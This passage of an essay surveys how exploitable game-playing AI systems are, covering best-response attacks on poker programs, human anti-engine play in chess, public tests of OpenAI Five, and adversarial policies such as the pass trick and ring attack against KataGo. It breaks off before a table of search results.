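Suppose the pot contains 4 big blinds and the attack has a 40% chance of winning if it checks. Checking is then worth 1.6 big blinds. If the attack bets 4, the victim folds 60% of the time and otherwise calls with its better hands, against which the attack wins only 25% of the time. The bet is worth 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × (0.25 × 8 − 0.75 × 4), or 2 big blinds, which is more than checking, so the attack bluffs. Folding is worth zero, and the attack folds if every other action is worth less.

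The assumption that nobody will bet again is crude, and a real best response would plan further ahead. Even so, the attack's average winnings are a lower bound on the victim's exploitability.

Lisý and Bowling tested four programs that had entered the annual competition. They included the second- and third-placed programs from 2016, Slumbot and Act1. They also tested a program they call Full Cards, which distinguishes every hand but knows only two bet sizes, the size of the pot and all-in (a bet of the whole stack). They played each deal twice with the seats swapped to reduce luck. These are the winnings of local best response in mbb/h under four settings:

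| Bets the attack may make | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot 2016 | Act1 2016 | Full Cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fold or call only) | 1,048 | 721 | 522 | 407 | −424 |
| Pot-sized or all-in, last two rounds | 4,040 | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 | −536 |
| 56 sizes, all rounds | 619 | 574 | 763 | 2,429 | 1,607 |
| 56 sizes, last two rounds | 5,062 | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 | 2,403 |

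Allowing for chance, every competition program lost more than 3,180 mbb/h under the setting that worked best against it, which is over four times what it would have lost by folding every hand. But in the 2016 competition, the margin in every match between the top three programs was less than 24 mbb/h.

Act1 proved the least exploitable of the four competition programs, but Slumbot beat it in the competition by a small margin. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) calls the two statistically indistinguishable in play. Yet local best response could win about 700 mbb/h more from Slumbot than from Act1, a gap that could not be seen in the competition results. The 2016 winner, Baby Tartanian8, was not available in time for the test. Lisý and Bowling expected it to be highly exploitable too, because its makers had simplified its strategy to fit the competition's disk limit.

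### How much the result depends on the attack

Hyperborean 2013 lost 619 mbb/h when the attack could bet from the start and 5,062 mbb/h when it had to wait until the third round. The list of bets was the same in both cases, so waiting could only remove options. The attack did worse with more options because it is greedy. It makes a large bet as soon as one looks profitable, and the victim folds before putting much money in the pot. If the attack checks for two rounds first, the pot grows and the attack learns more about the victim's cards before it bets. A tester who tried only the first setting would have underestimated the program's exploitability by a factor of at least eight.

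The different settings also help locate the weakness. Most of the winnings came from pot-sized and all-in bets, which the competition programs' simplified games almost always included, so the programs were losing heavily in situations they had prepared for. Lisý and Bowling attribute these losses to grouping hands together, which makes a program play two hands the same way even when it should play them differently.

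Full Cards shows the opposite problem. When both sides used only the bet sizes Full Cards was built to handle, local best response lost 536 mbb/h to it. A true best response under the same restriction would have won 90, so the attack missed a real weakness. Lisý and Bowling then allowed 56 bet sizes, and the attack won 2,403 mbb/h. Full Cards can respond to an unfamiliar bet only by treating it as a familiar one of similar size. A handful of unusual sizes, such as the smallest legal bet and eight times the pot, were enough for the attack to win 1,849 mbb/h.

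Moravčík and colleagues' program, DeepStack, avoids both weaknesses. Each time it has to act, it calculates a new strategy for the current cards and bets instead of storing a complete strategy in advance. It usually looks ahead to the end of the betting round, and a neural network estimates what each possible hand would be worth after that. DeepStack is still a fixed model, because the same situation always leads to the same action probabilities even though it calculates them during the game.

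There is even a theoretical upper limit on its exploitability. If the network's estimates are off by less than ε and the program repeats its calculation *T* times at each decision, its exploitability is below

*k*₁ε + *k*₂/√*T*

where *k*₁ and *k*₂ depend only on the game. Better estimates and more calculation therefore bring the strategy as close to optimal as one likes. But the version that actually played considered just a few bet sizes so that it could act as fast as a person. Moravčík and colleagues acknowledge that this voids the guarantee.

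Local best response lost to DeepStack in every setting tested, by 383 to 775 mbb/h. The settings included the 56 bet sizes that had exposed Full Cards, a similar-looking program. This is good evidence that DeepStack's weaknesses, if any, are harder to find than those of Full Cards, but not that they are small.

### Attacks that learn

Local best response relies on assumptions specific to poker, which Timbers and colleagues replaced with learning. Their attack plays many games against a fixed victim and trains a neural network to predict which actions lead to wins. It uses this network to guide a search several moves deep. Like local best response, the attack uses its access to the victim's strategy to work out which cards the victim may hold.

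They compared the two attacks on simple hold'em strategies whose exact exploitability was known. Against a player who acts at random, the learned attack found 99% of the exploitability and local best response only 65%. Against one who always calls, the learned attack found 69% and local best response 99%. Local best response did so well there because it assumes that everyone will check or call to the end, which is what this opponent does. Each attack alone would have made one of the players look much safer than it was, so it is worth trying several attacks and reporting the most successful.

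Timbers and colleagues then trained their own version of AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself, and attacked it in Go and chess. Their Go program won every game against two older programs, even without searching ahead. The attack still learned to beat it at every search setting they tried, but took much longer when the Go program searched more.

The attacker won by playing until the board was almost full, when both sides passed. AlphaZero predicted with confidence that it had won. Human players would have agreed, because they would have removed the attacker's dead stones before counting. Most computer Go software leaves those stones on the board, and scored that way, the attacker won. Timbers and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero had encountered such positions only early in its training and had since forgotten that passing there loses. Passing was a real mistake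 under the rules of the test, but it is weak evidence of how the program would do against a person playing by the usual rules.

In chess, the attack beat a version of the victim from early in its training but not versions with at least twice as much training. Timbers and colleagues think it failed against the later versions because it never won a game by chance at the beginning and so had nothing to learn from. Its failure therefore doesn't show that those versions were robust. The chess victim was not especially strong, since it could beat the popular program Stockfish only on its lower settings.

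*Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic* (Rubin, 2026) reports a more recent experiment, using a card game designed for AI competitions. ByteRL, which won in 2022, chooses its moves with a neural network and doesn't search ahead. Rubin built a program that does. It generates several sets of cards the opponent might have, plans a whole turn, and checks how the plan would turn out against each set. This kind of search is "unsound" because it isn't guaranteed to approach optimal play, so one might expect it to introduce new weaknesses.

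The new program won 50.5% of its games against ByteRL, so the two were almost evenly matched. Rubin then trained an attacker against a fixed copy of each. The attacker won 90.1% of its games against ByteRL and 61.9% against the new program.

The comparison is imperfect because the new program's settings differed between the two tests. In the attack tests, it knew its opponent's deck and considered 16 possible sets of hidden cards. In the head-to-head games, it had to guess the deck and considered 64 sets. When Rubin repeated the attack with 64 sets, the attacker's win rate rose to 69.3%, so considering more possibilities made the program somewhat easier to exploit. Both versions were still much harder to exploit than ByteRL. Rubin did not attack the version that beat ByteRL in 51.35% of 10,000 games under the competition's official time limit.

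### Losses in actual matches

For limit hold'em, Bowling and colleagues compare the exact exploitability of eight older programs with their losses to Cepheus. All eight came from the University of Alberta, and each played two million hands:

| Program | Exploitability (mbb/h) | Loss to Cepheus (mbb/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 298 | 27.4 |
| Polaris 2007 | 276 | 26.2 |
| Hyperborean 2008 | 267 | 22.5 |
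| Polaris 2008 | 235 | 22.2 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 18.9 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135 | 10.8 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8.0 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37 | 9.2 |

Moravčík and colleagues seem to go too far when they call the relationship between exploitability and head-to-head results in limit hold'em "indiscernible". More exploitable programs generally lost more to Cepheus, and in the 2010 competition the most exploitable program also had the worst result against Rockhopper. The main exception is Hyperborean 2009, which did better against Cepheus than its predecessor did, even though it was much more exploitable. Its designers solved the game in separate pieces, which let them distinguish more hands but removed any guarantee about the worst case.

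However, exploitability predicted the size of the losses poorly. A best response would have won between 4 and 23 times as much as Cepheus did. Cepheus is designed to avoid losing and does not adapt to its opponent's weaknesses. How much a near-optimal player wins from a bad one also varies by game. Timbers and colleagues trained a weak program on two small games and tested it against a near-optimal player, which won 87% of the available winnings in a dice game but only 30% in simplified poker.

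People who played Cepheus online lost far more than the old programs. Bowling and colleagues took the 821 usernames with at least 500 hands and used half of each player's hands to sort them into five groups by skill. They measured losses on the other half so that luck wouldn't distort the results. The weakest group lost 225 mbb/h. The strongest lost 87, about three times as much as Hyperborean 2007. Nobody knows how exploitable these players were, because you can't ask a person what they would do with each of 1,326 hands. But a program with a large known weakness can evidently lose less in ordinary play than a fairly experienced person.

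Professionals did not profit much from such weaknesses either. Polaris narrowly lost to professionals in 2007 and narrowly beat them in 2008. The 2008 version contained five component strategies, and Johanson and colleagues later calculated that best responses would have won between 227 and 264 mbb/h against them. Professionals would have been happy to win 50 mbb/h, but they lost the 2008 match.

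In no-limit hold'em, a team of professionals beat the program Claudico by 91 mbb/h in 2015. Schmid notes that this was on the edge of statistical significance even after 80,000 hands. Claudico relied on abstraction, like the competition programs that lost more than 3,180 mbb/h to local best response. The comparison is loose because the figures come from different programs, but a gap of about 35 to 1 is hard to explain that way. The professionals probably won by less because they had far less information. Local best response is given the probability that its opponent will take each action with every possible hand. A human player sees only what the program does with the cards it was dealt, and often doesn't see those cards.

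For DeepStack, the attack and the matches gave consistent results. Moravčík and colleagues recruited 33 professionals, who played 44,852 hands and lost an average of 492 mbb/h. After a statistical correction for luck, the average loss was 486 ± 40 mbb/h. Eleven of the professionals completed the full 3,000 hands, and DeepStack beat ten of them by a statistically significant margin. The best of the eleven lost 70 mbb/h, which could have been due to chance.

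These results don't rule out a serious weakness. Three thousand hands is a short time to find one, and nobody had a copy of DeepStack to practise on. Only the top three finishers received prize money, which may have encouraged players who were behind to take risks. A rival program, Libratus, had a longer test in 2017, when it beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands. But its makers were repairing it overnight, so its opponents didn't face a fixed model.

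Exploitability predicts losses much better when it is low. Cepheus can't lose more than about 1 mbb/h on average to any opponent, even one who has studied it, as long as it plays both seats equally often. We can't make a similar prediction from an exploitability of 300 or 3,000 mbb/h, because the loss depends on how much the opponent knows. The professionals had to learn about the program during their matches, while they were losing chips to it. An opponent who could query a copy beforehand, as local best response does, would be in a much better position to win chips from it.

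## Chess and early Go: did human tricks against engines last?

Chess players had better access to their opponents than the poker professionals did. Anyone could buy a chess program, or engine, and before at least one championship match the human player received a copy of the opposing engine. From 1996 to 2005, the best players could still occasionally beat leading engines, sometimes with moves they would not have chosen against a person.

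### How anti-engine play worked

An engine of that period searched sequences of moves to a certain depth and scored the resulting positions with a formula called the evaluation function. The formula gave a lot of weight to the pieces each side had left, with adjustments for factors such as king safety.

Slow plans worked because engines could search only a limited number of moves ahead. If the search covered the next ten half-moves and a threat took fifteen to arrive, the engine chose its moves as if there were no threat. Programmers call this the horizon effect. Sometimes a little more search would have been enough to avoid it. In 1993 an early version of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, lost from a good position against the Danish player Svend Hamann. According to JBNielsen's *24 February 1993*, a few more seconds of search would have ruled out the bad moves.

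In a closed position, the two sides' pawns block each other and there is little to capture. A player makes progress by moving pieces to better squares over many turns and then advancing a pawn at the right moment. An engine searching ten half-moves ahead might find nothing that changed the score much, so it had little basis for preferring a useful move to a pointless one. Engines did much better in open positions full of captures and checks.

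A fortress is a defensive arrangement that the opponent can't break through, even with a large advantage in material. It exploits the engine's evaluation function. Mackenzie (2008), in *More on computers and humans*, describes stumbling into one in 2004 against the commercial engine Fritz 7, which was playing White at reduced strength. He had lost material through a blunder, but the engine advanced its pawns in the wrong order, and by move 45 nothing could get through. A player can claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Fritz twice pushed a pawn just before the count ran out, so the game wasn't drawn until move 192. Fritz 9, at full strength, still gave White a 2.6-pawn advantage after fifteen minutes of analysis. Mackenzie thought any person could see within fifteen seconds that White had no way through, although in a postscript he found a few things White could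 try.

Players used odd openings to take an engine out of its opening book, the stored library from which it plays its first moves, and force it to calculate for itself. This was probably the least successful of the tricks. In a 1997 game against Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov, then world champion, began by moving his queen's pawn one square. He expected the engine to play the opening worse without its book, but he only drew.

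### The matches of 1996 to 2006

These were the best-known matches on equal terms:

| Match | Human wins | Draws | Engine wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kasparov–Deep Blue, 1996 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Kasparov–Deep Blue, 1997 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Kramnik–Deep Fritz, 2002 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Kasparov–Deep Junior, early 2003 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Kasparov–X3D Fritz, November 2003 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Adams–Hydra, 2005 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
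| Kramnik–Deep Fritz, 2006 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

In the last game of their 1996 match, Kasparov slowly improved his position while Deep Blue did very little, until its pieces were stuck in a corner with hardly any moves. IBM upgraded the machine before the rematch, and the same approach worked less well. For the second game in 1997, Kasparov chose a closed opening because he thought Deep Blue would struggle to find a plan. Deep Blue passed up the chance to win two pawns and played a quiet move that shut down his counterplay. He found this so unlike a computer that he suspected human help. He resigned, and his friends told him the next morning that he could have forced a draw. Kasparov complained that anti-computer chess wasn't his style, so he was giving up some of his strengths to avoid the engine's.

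Vladimir Kramnik, who took the title from Kasparov in 2000, had a better chance to prepare. Laight (2001), in *BrainsinBahrain website replies to Kasparovchess website questions*, reproduces the organisers' confirmation that a copy of Deep Fritz had gone to Kramnik's assistant in August 2001. The match began in Bahrain in October 2002. Kramnik won the second and third games by playing patiently for long-term advantage. He then lost the fifth through a blunder and the sixth after sacrificing a piece for an attack, which was risky because engines defend accurately. Like Kasparov in 1997, he resigned a position he could probably have drawn.

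In 2003, Kasparov won a game against X3D Fritz from a blocked position in which the engine moved its pieces back and forth aimlessly. Two years later, Hydra, a special-purpose machine with 64 processors, beat the world number seven, Michael Adams, by 5½ to ½, though Adams had prepared much less thoroughly than Kramnik. Chess writers often cite Ruslan Ponomariov's win over Fritz in Bilbao in November 2005 as the last time a person beat a leading engine in a serious game on equal terms.

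In his 2006 match against Deep Fritz, Kramnik could look at the engine's opening book during the games. He steered the first five into quiet positions, drawing four and losing one because he overlooked a checkmate on the next move. Needing a win in the sixth, he played more aggressively and lost. Anti-engine play still got him draws but no longer won games. Deep Fritz wasn't even the best engine available, as Doggers pointed out the following week in *Rybka's immortal game*. In *Man vs Machine in the Time of COVID*, Smerdon calls Kramnik's match the last human–computer match on even terms.

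### Nakamura's wins over Rybka

The tricks lasted longer in fast online games, where a player could face the same engine over and over. In *Hikaru Nakamura Crushes Computer In Blitz Chess*, Copeland remembers masters learning by trial and error to draw against Rybka, the leading engine in 2008, and then to beat it, because it kept repeating the strategic mistakes of earlier games. He admits his memory is a little shaky.

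In the most famous of these games, Hikaru Nakamura and Rybka had three minutes each for all their moves. Nakamura let the engine gain space until the pawns were completely blocked, then gave up both rooks for less valuable pieces, so the engine's evaluation put it well ahead. A draw would have scored worse than that, so Rybka pushed a pawn to avoid one as the fifty-move limit approached. The push was a serious mistake, and Nakamura eventually broke through and won in 271 moves.

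Nakamura could rely on the engine to accept the rooks and refuse the draw, just as a player who always chooses paper can rely on an opponent who plays too much rock. A human opponent would probably have taken the draw, at least the second time. But the three-minute limit restricted the engine's search, so the game is weaker evidence about how Rybka would have done with hours to search.

Some years later, Klein reported in *Stockfish Outlasts "Rybkamura"* that the engine Stockfish had beaten Nakamura 3–1 in a match of long games. Nakamura had Rybka's help in two of them and began the other two a pawn ahead.

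### Why the tricks stopped winning

Faster computers pushed the search horizon further away, but better software also helped. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second. In 2009 a mobile phone running the engine Hiarcs examined fewer than 20,000 a second and won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw, a result that corresponds to about the same playing strength as Deep Blue's. Ten games is a small sample, but the difference in speed is ten-thousandfold, so engines must also have become much better at choosing which lines to search and at scoring positions.

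Stockfish's scoring of positions improved again in 2020, when its developers added a small neural network to its evaluation function. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) tests several versions of Stockfish on positions that an older version had misjudged while losing to AlphaZero, and describes the network's effect as "quite remarkable".

Targeted fixes have a more mixed record. Mackenzie suggested in 2008 that programmers could add a routine to detect blocked positions, but he expected trouble with positions that were almost blocked. A similar difficulty appeared in April 2020, when David Smerdon, an Australian grandmaster, played six games against Komodo at "knight odds", with the engine starting without one of its knights. Without that handicap, their ratings predicted that he would score half a point in a hundred games.

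Smerdon planned to exchange pieces and keep the position locked. He lost the first game and won the next two. Overnight, Komodo's co-developer Larry Kaufman changed the program to avoid the French Defence, which both men thought made the human's job easier. Smerdon recounts in *Knight Slays Dragon* that he switched to the Stonewall Dutch, in which Black blocks the centre with pawns, and won all three remaining games. His extra knight makes it hard to say how much his strategy contributed. Still, the change addressed only one opening, and Smerdon already had another that led to the same kind of position.

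By 2025 an extra knight was no longer enough in fast games, even for Nakamura. He played 16 games against LeelaKnightOdds, a version of the engine Leela Chess Zero adapted to starting without a knight. *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (Damas Clásicas, 2025) quotes Kaufman's count of one win, two draws and 13 losses for Nakamura. Other players in the world's top 50 had scored 4% in 80 games against that version.

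People do better against engines in slower games, but not by much. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes 31 long games in which the engine started without a rook. Its opponents ranged from good club players to international masters, and it won 18 games, drew eight and lost five. The people who won did so by simplifying into winning endgames. The engine now creates closed positions itself when it is behind. *Leela odds challenges on Lichess* (2026) notes that in games where the engine gives up a queen for a knight, it often aims for positions in which the human can't easily make progress without giving back material.

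Repeated attempts can still beat these programs. *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy*, by a Lichess user called ArnieChipmunk, describes waiting for LeelaKnightOdds to choose a particular first move, then steering it into an eighteenth-century opening with a rook sacrifice that Morphy had devised. The player won after several failures. Because the engine starts without a knight, this is a much smaller feat than beating it without a handicap, but the method is similar to the one people used against Rybka in 2008.

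### Blind spots in current engines

Engines still misjudge some fortresses. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a game in which Leela built a fortress from a losing position and drew against Stockfish. After examining 11 billion positions, Stockfish still rated its advantage as equivalent to seven pawns. For over 100 moves, its score stayed above three pawns, which normally means a better than 99% chance of winning. *Diversifying AI* (2023) collects other positions that engines misjudge, including a checkmate that the losing side can delay with many pointless moves. An engine has to search through these delays, which a person can see won't help.

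More search often removes such errors. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles in which Leela's neural network has the right move at an intermediate stage of its calculation but drops it by the final stage. With enough search, the full engine found these moves again. *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025) used reinforcement learning to generate positions that Stockfish often needs a long search to solve, probably because they have so many pieces on the board.

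Beating an engine with a trick is much harder than setting it a puzzle, because the puzzle starts from a chosen position, while an attacker has to reach that position against an engine that outplays them on nearly every other move. Draws are also an obstacle. Most experts expect perfect play in chess to end in a draw, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, an engine that never loses has an exploitability of zero, even if it fails to win against a fortress. An adversary would have to find positions that make the engine lose, as Nakamura did when Rybka refused to settle for a draw. Go as usually played has no draws, so a trick there doesn't face the same obstacle.

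As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published an adversary that beats a current top chess engine the way Wang and colleagues' adversary beats KataGo. The attack by Timbers and colleagues worked only against an early version of their own chess program. This is some evidence that chess engines are harder to exploit, but few people seem to have made a serious attempt. Human players didn't search very hard by a computer's standards. The seven matches in the table total 42 games, and each match was usually against a new engine, so a player could rarely come back with an improved version of a trick that had nearly worked. The disappearance of human wins shows that engines improved faster than a few grandmasters could find new weaknesses, but we can't infer from it what an adversary would find with a fixed copy and millions of practice games.

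### Go before 2022

Strong Go programs arrived later and had almost the opposite weaknesses. From about 2006, most used Monte Carlo tree search, which in its early form rated a move by simulating many games from it and averaging the results. Averaging works well against slow plans, but it can hide a trap that depends on one exact reply.

Capturing races caused particular trouble for early Go programs. In a capturing race, each of two groups of stones can survive only by capturing the other first. A person can often tell who will win by counting the empty points next to each group. The early programs simulated games with nearly random moves, so the side that should lose won many of the simulated races, and the average result was badly wrong.

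Ladders, in which a player chases a stone diagonally across the board and threatens to capture it at every step, were awkward for a different reason. The outcome depends on what lies at the far end, which may be dozens of moves away. Beginners learn to follow a ladder because every reply is forced, but a program would not normally search that far along one line. Programmers usually dealt with this by working out ladders in a separate routine and giving the answer to the neural network as part of its input, as in AlphaGo and KataGo.

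The most famous human win came in March 2016, in the fourth game of a match between DeepMind's AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. Lee had lost the first three games. At move 78, he wedged a stone between two of AlphaGo's. AlphaGo's network had put the chance of a human playing there at about one in 10,000. AlphaGo replied badly, but its estimate of its chances of winning didn't drop sharply until about eight moves later. It then played several plainly bad moves and lost.

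Lee lost the fifth game, so there is little sign that he had found a repeatable trick. A stronger version of AlphaGo won 60 online games against professionals around the new year of 2017 and beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, 3–0 that May. DeepMind then retired it without releasing a copy for others to practise on. Despite these results, people had not run out of ways to beat top Go programs. Wang and colleagues' adversary later found the ring attack, and *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) confirms that a human expert can carry it out.

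### OpenAI Five against the public

OpenAI ran a much larger human test in April 2019. Its program OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five characters, called heroes, try to destroy the main building in each other's base. The program had just beaten the world champions 2–0 in a version of the game limited to 17 heroes. OpenAI opened the program to the public for just over three days, partly to find out how exploitable it was (OpenAI, 2019). The company already knew that clever strategies could beat its earlier one-against-one program.

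Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that OpenAI Five played 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams and won 99.4% of them. It lost 42 games to 29 teams. The win rate includes 3,140 games that the human side abandoned, some of them before the main game had begun. Without those games it would be 99.0%.

OpenAI had switched off OpenAI Five's learning, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*, so teams could repeat whatever worked. The public needed 459 games to get its first win. One team eventually won ten games, almost a quarter of all the human victories. According to ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2*, its players avoided group fights, which OpenAI Five relied on heavily, and attacked buildings in different parts of the map. They also used invisibility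 to escape and killed the computer-controlled soldiers that would otherwise have helped OpenAI Five attack their base.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, said that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that works on hand-programmed bots. The results partly support him, since the winners were mostly elite players. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* adds that even the teams with at least one win won only 24% of their games. But a team that wins ten times with the same approach has found a real weakness, which the bot's overall win rate of 99.4% obscures. Players had only a weekend to look for other weaknesses and no private copy to practise on.

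Berner and colleagues later trained a second program, Rerun, with about a fifth of the computing power used for OpenAI Five. Rerun won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five, which had lost only 0.6% of its games to the public. A best response to OpenAI Five would therefore win at least as often as Rerun did. But Rerun was a stronger player overall, so its success doesn't point to a specific flaw in OpenAI Five.

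## Go: how an adversary trained against a fixed KataGo wins

An adversarial policy is a strategy that a program learns in order to make one particular opponent fail through ordinary legal actions. It may be useless against anyone else, whereas Rerun beat OpenAI Five by being the better player. Before the work on KataGo, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues produced such strategies in simulated robot games (*Adversarial Policies*, 2019).

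### Robots that win by lying down

In one of these games, a humanoid robot tries to run past another robot to a finish line. The runner had learned by practising against earlier versions of its opponent, in a project where training lasted 680 million to 1,360 million timesteps. Gleave and colleagues kept the runner fixed and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million timesteps. The blocker could observe the runner's actions but not its network weights.

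The new blocker lay contorted on the ground and never stood up, and the runner usually fell over without touching it. The blocker won 86% of the games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker that ran and pushed.

To find out why the adversarial blocker won, Gleave and colleagues blinded the runner by replacing its information about the blocker's position with a constant value. The blinded runner did worse against the normal blocker, losing 78% of the games, but it won 99% against the adversary, which lay on the ground. The adversary had therefore been winning by influencing what the runner saw. A blocker that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of its games, so strange behavior alone doesn't explain the result.

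The attack was less reliable elsewhere. In sumo wrestling, where a robot loses if it falls, the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim usually fell over while trying to tackle it, but two others lost less often to the kneeling adversary than to a normal opponent. The attack did poorly against four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues suspect this was because an adversary with fewer joints controls less of what the victim observes.

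Gleave and colleagues then gave the runner more training against the adversary, whose win rate fell to about 10%. A runner trained only against the adversary forgot how to get past a normal blocker, though training against both reduced this problem. But a new adversary, trained against the improved runner, won at least as often as the first had. It lay down where the runner would trip over it. The researchers found this somewhat encouraging because the new adversary had to make physical contact instead of just confusing the runner.

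They also defended using a fixed victim. In safety-critical work, engineers normally test a model and then freeze it, so that further training doesn't introduce new faults. But these robots were far from superhuman, and a small error can make a walking robot fall, so KataGo was a much harder target.

### Training against KataGo

Given a position, KataGo's neural network estimates how likely each move is to be the right one and how likely the player is to win. The search then looks ahead along the promising moves, evaluates the positions they lead to, and spends most of its remaining visits on the lines it evaluates favorably. Without search, KataGo plays a move the network recommends.

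Wang and colleagues based their adversary on KataGo's software but gave it a much smaller network with random starting weights. Copying KataGo's weights would have violated their threat model, and they also thought a random start would make the adversary more likely to find KataGo's weaknesses than to become a slightly stronger version of KataGo.

KataGo normally learns from games against itself. The adversary instead played against a fixed KataGo and learned only from its own turns. Learning from KataGo's turns as well would have trained it to imitate KataGo.

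The search also had to change. An ordinary Go program searches as if its opponent would choose moves the way it does, so it can miss a flaw peculiar to that opponent. Whenever the adversary's search reached a position with KataGo to move, it sampled a move from the probabilities given by KataGo's network. The adversary could therefore plan to exploit a mistake that KataGo was likely to make, even if no sensible player would make it.

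This method treats KataGo as if it never searched. Wang and colleagues also tried a more accurate version that runs KataGo's whole search at each of KataGo's turns in the adversary's search. But if KataGo uses 4,096 visits a move, this version takes about 4,096 times as much computation, so they mostly used the simpler method.

A player with random weights would lose every game to a strong KataGo and have little chance of discovering what wins. Wang and colleagues therefore started with older, weaker networks published by KataGo's developers, and moved to a stronger one each time the adversary was winning more than half its games. For the ring attack, they then let the newest network search, raising its visits in stages to 131,072. The adversary also learned to predict details such as who would own each point on the board at the end, so it could learn even from games it lost.

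### The pass trick

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and try to surround more of the board than their opponent. A player may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. The board often still has a few "dead" stones, which their owner could not save if play continued. Human players remove these before counting the score, but most Go software leaves them on the board, as in the attack by Timbers and colleagues. Under the software's usual rules, called Tromp–Taylor, players score one point for each of their stones and for each empty intersection in a region that only their stones border. A single dead enemy stone can therefore prevent a player from scoring the empty intersections in a large region.

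The first adversary exploited this. According to the project's page *Pass attack*, it secured one corner, let KataGo have the rest of the board, and scattered weak stones there. KataGo could easily have captured most of them but passed instead. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game. It won because its corner counted in full, while the scattered stones kept much of KataGo's area from counting.

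This worked in 99.9% of games against the newest KataGo network playing without search, which is roughly as strong as a top-100 European player. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 sampled games. After playing its last stone, the network predicted on average that it would win by about 135 points, but it was one pass away from losing by about 86.

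Beating some of KataGo's networks hardly required a trained adversary. An older network, playing without search, lost every test game to an opponent that placed stones at random and passed whenever passing would win the game.

KataGo was safe from both versions of the attack when it used just 32 visits of search per move. With 8 visits, it still lost 88% of its games to the adversary that simulated its search exactly, but only 15% to the one whose method needed less compute.

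### Was it only a technicality?

Many Go players thought KataGo had really won these games. In a November 2022 Reddit thread about the first version of the paper, one critic, Kellin Pelrine, who later joined the project, argued that the attack was aimed less at the model than at the documentation of its scoring rules. KataGo's developers had trained it with a modified form of Tromp–Taylor that removes some dead stones automatically. If the removed stones included the adversary's scattered ones, KataGo was right to pass under the rules it was trained on.

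Adam Gleave replied that the modification didn't apply. It removes stones only from territory that is safe even if its owner passes for the rest of the game. KataGo's territory in these games didn't meet that standard, so KataGo would have lost under its training rules as well. Pelrine then accepted that there was probably more to the attack than an exploit of the rules.

The argument went similarly in the LessWrong discussion of *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*. One Go player who had called the result an artefact of automatic scoring withdrew the claim after checking the definitions. Another commenter pointed out that KataGo stops passing when given a small amount of search. That is hard to explain if KataGo was playing correctly by different rules, because more search would then have confirmed that passing was right.

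Wang and colleagues had also switched off KataGo's option to end decided games sooner for the benefit of human opponents, so that option does not explain why it passed early.

The pass was therefore a real mistake, but I would not call it important for people who use KataGo, because they nearly always let it search and usually count the score in the human way. The first version of the paper had made the stronger claim that the adversary won more than half its games against a KataGo with enough search to be "near-superhuman". David Wu, KataGo's creator, objected in the Reddit discussion that this amount of search, 64 visits, is near-superhuman only in familiar kinds of position. When Wang and colleagues repeated their tests with settings closer to normal match play, the trick no longer worked even at 32 visits.

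### Capturing a ring

Wang and colleagues next blocked the trick by forbidding KataGo to pass while it had any legal move outside its own secure territory. The patched program was nearly as strong as the original and won all 1,000 test games against the first adversary. They then trained a second adversary against the patched version.

The second adversary wins by capturing stones, and capture works the same way under every set of rules. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points directly next to the group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is normally safe because the opponent can't fill both at once.

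The adversary first places a small group in an area that KataGo dominates. KataGo surrounds the group, and the surrounding stones form a ring. The adversary slowly encircles the ring from the outside, then fills its liberties while KataGo plays elsewhere. By the time KataGo reacts, it's too late to save the ring, and losing so many stones decides the game.

*Game analysis*, on the project's website, follows one such game, in which KataGo used 1,600 visits a move. The adversary opened so badly that by move 9 KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90%. At move 20 the adversary started a small group that looked dead, and from move 74 it used those stones to help encircle a ring of KataGo's stones. KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move at any time until move 189. Pelrine, who analysed the game, thought that someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found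 that move.

In another game, KataGo's estimate of its chances of winning fell from 91% to under 1% between two of its turns. The estimate then rose above 99% again and changed direction three more times before the adversary captured the ring.

Wu's theory is that this happens because KataGo counts some liberties more than once. The layers of its network pass information mainly between neighbouring points on the board. To count a group's liberties, the network could pass the total from one side of each stone to the stone on the other side, adding new liberties at each step. This works for a line of stones, even one with branches. In a ring, the total can go all the way round and include the same liberties again, so a ring with six might register as having twelve or eighteen and look safe.

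In the discussion under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu supported this explanation with pairs of positions. When he broke the ring but kept the other tactically important features, the misjudgement disappeared. He was more than 70% confident that the explanation was broadly right, together with the rarity of big rings in training games. Wang and colleagues found some related evidence inside the network. When they broke a ring by changing a single stone, a few components at one layer responded very differently.

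The network's design can't fully explain the weakness, though. *Vision transformer* describes a Go program the team built around a transformer, a type of network that can relate distant points directly. The team estimated that the program was just short of superhuman strength, and the original ring attack still worked on it. The shortage of rings in training may matter more than how the network passes information.

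### How much search helps

The ring adversary always used 600 visits a move. These were its results against the newest KataGo network:

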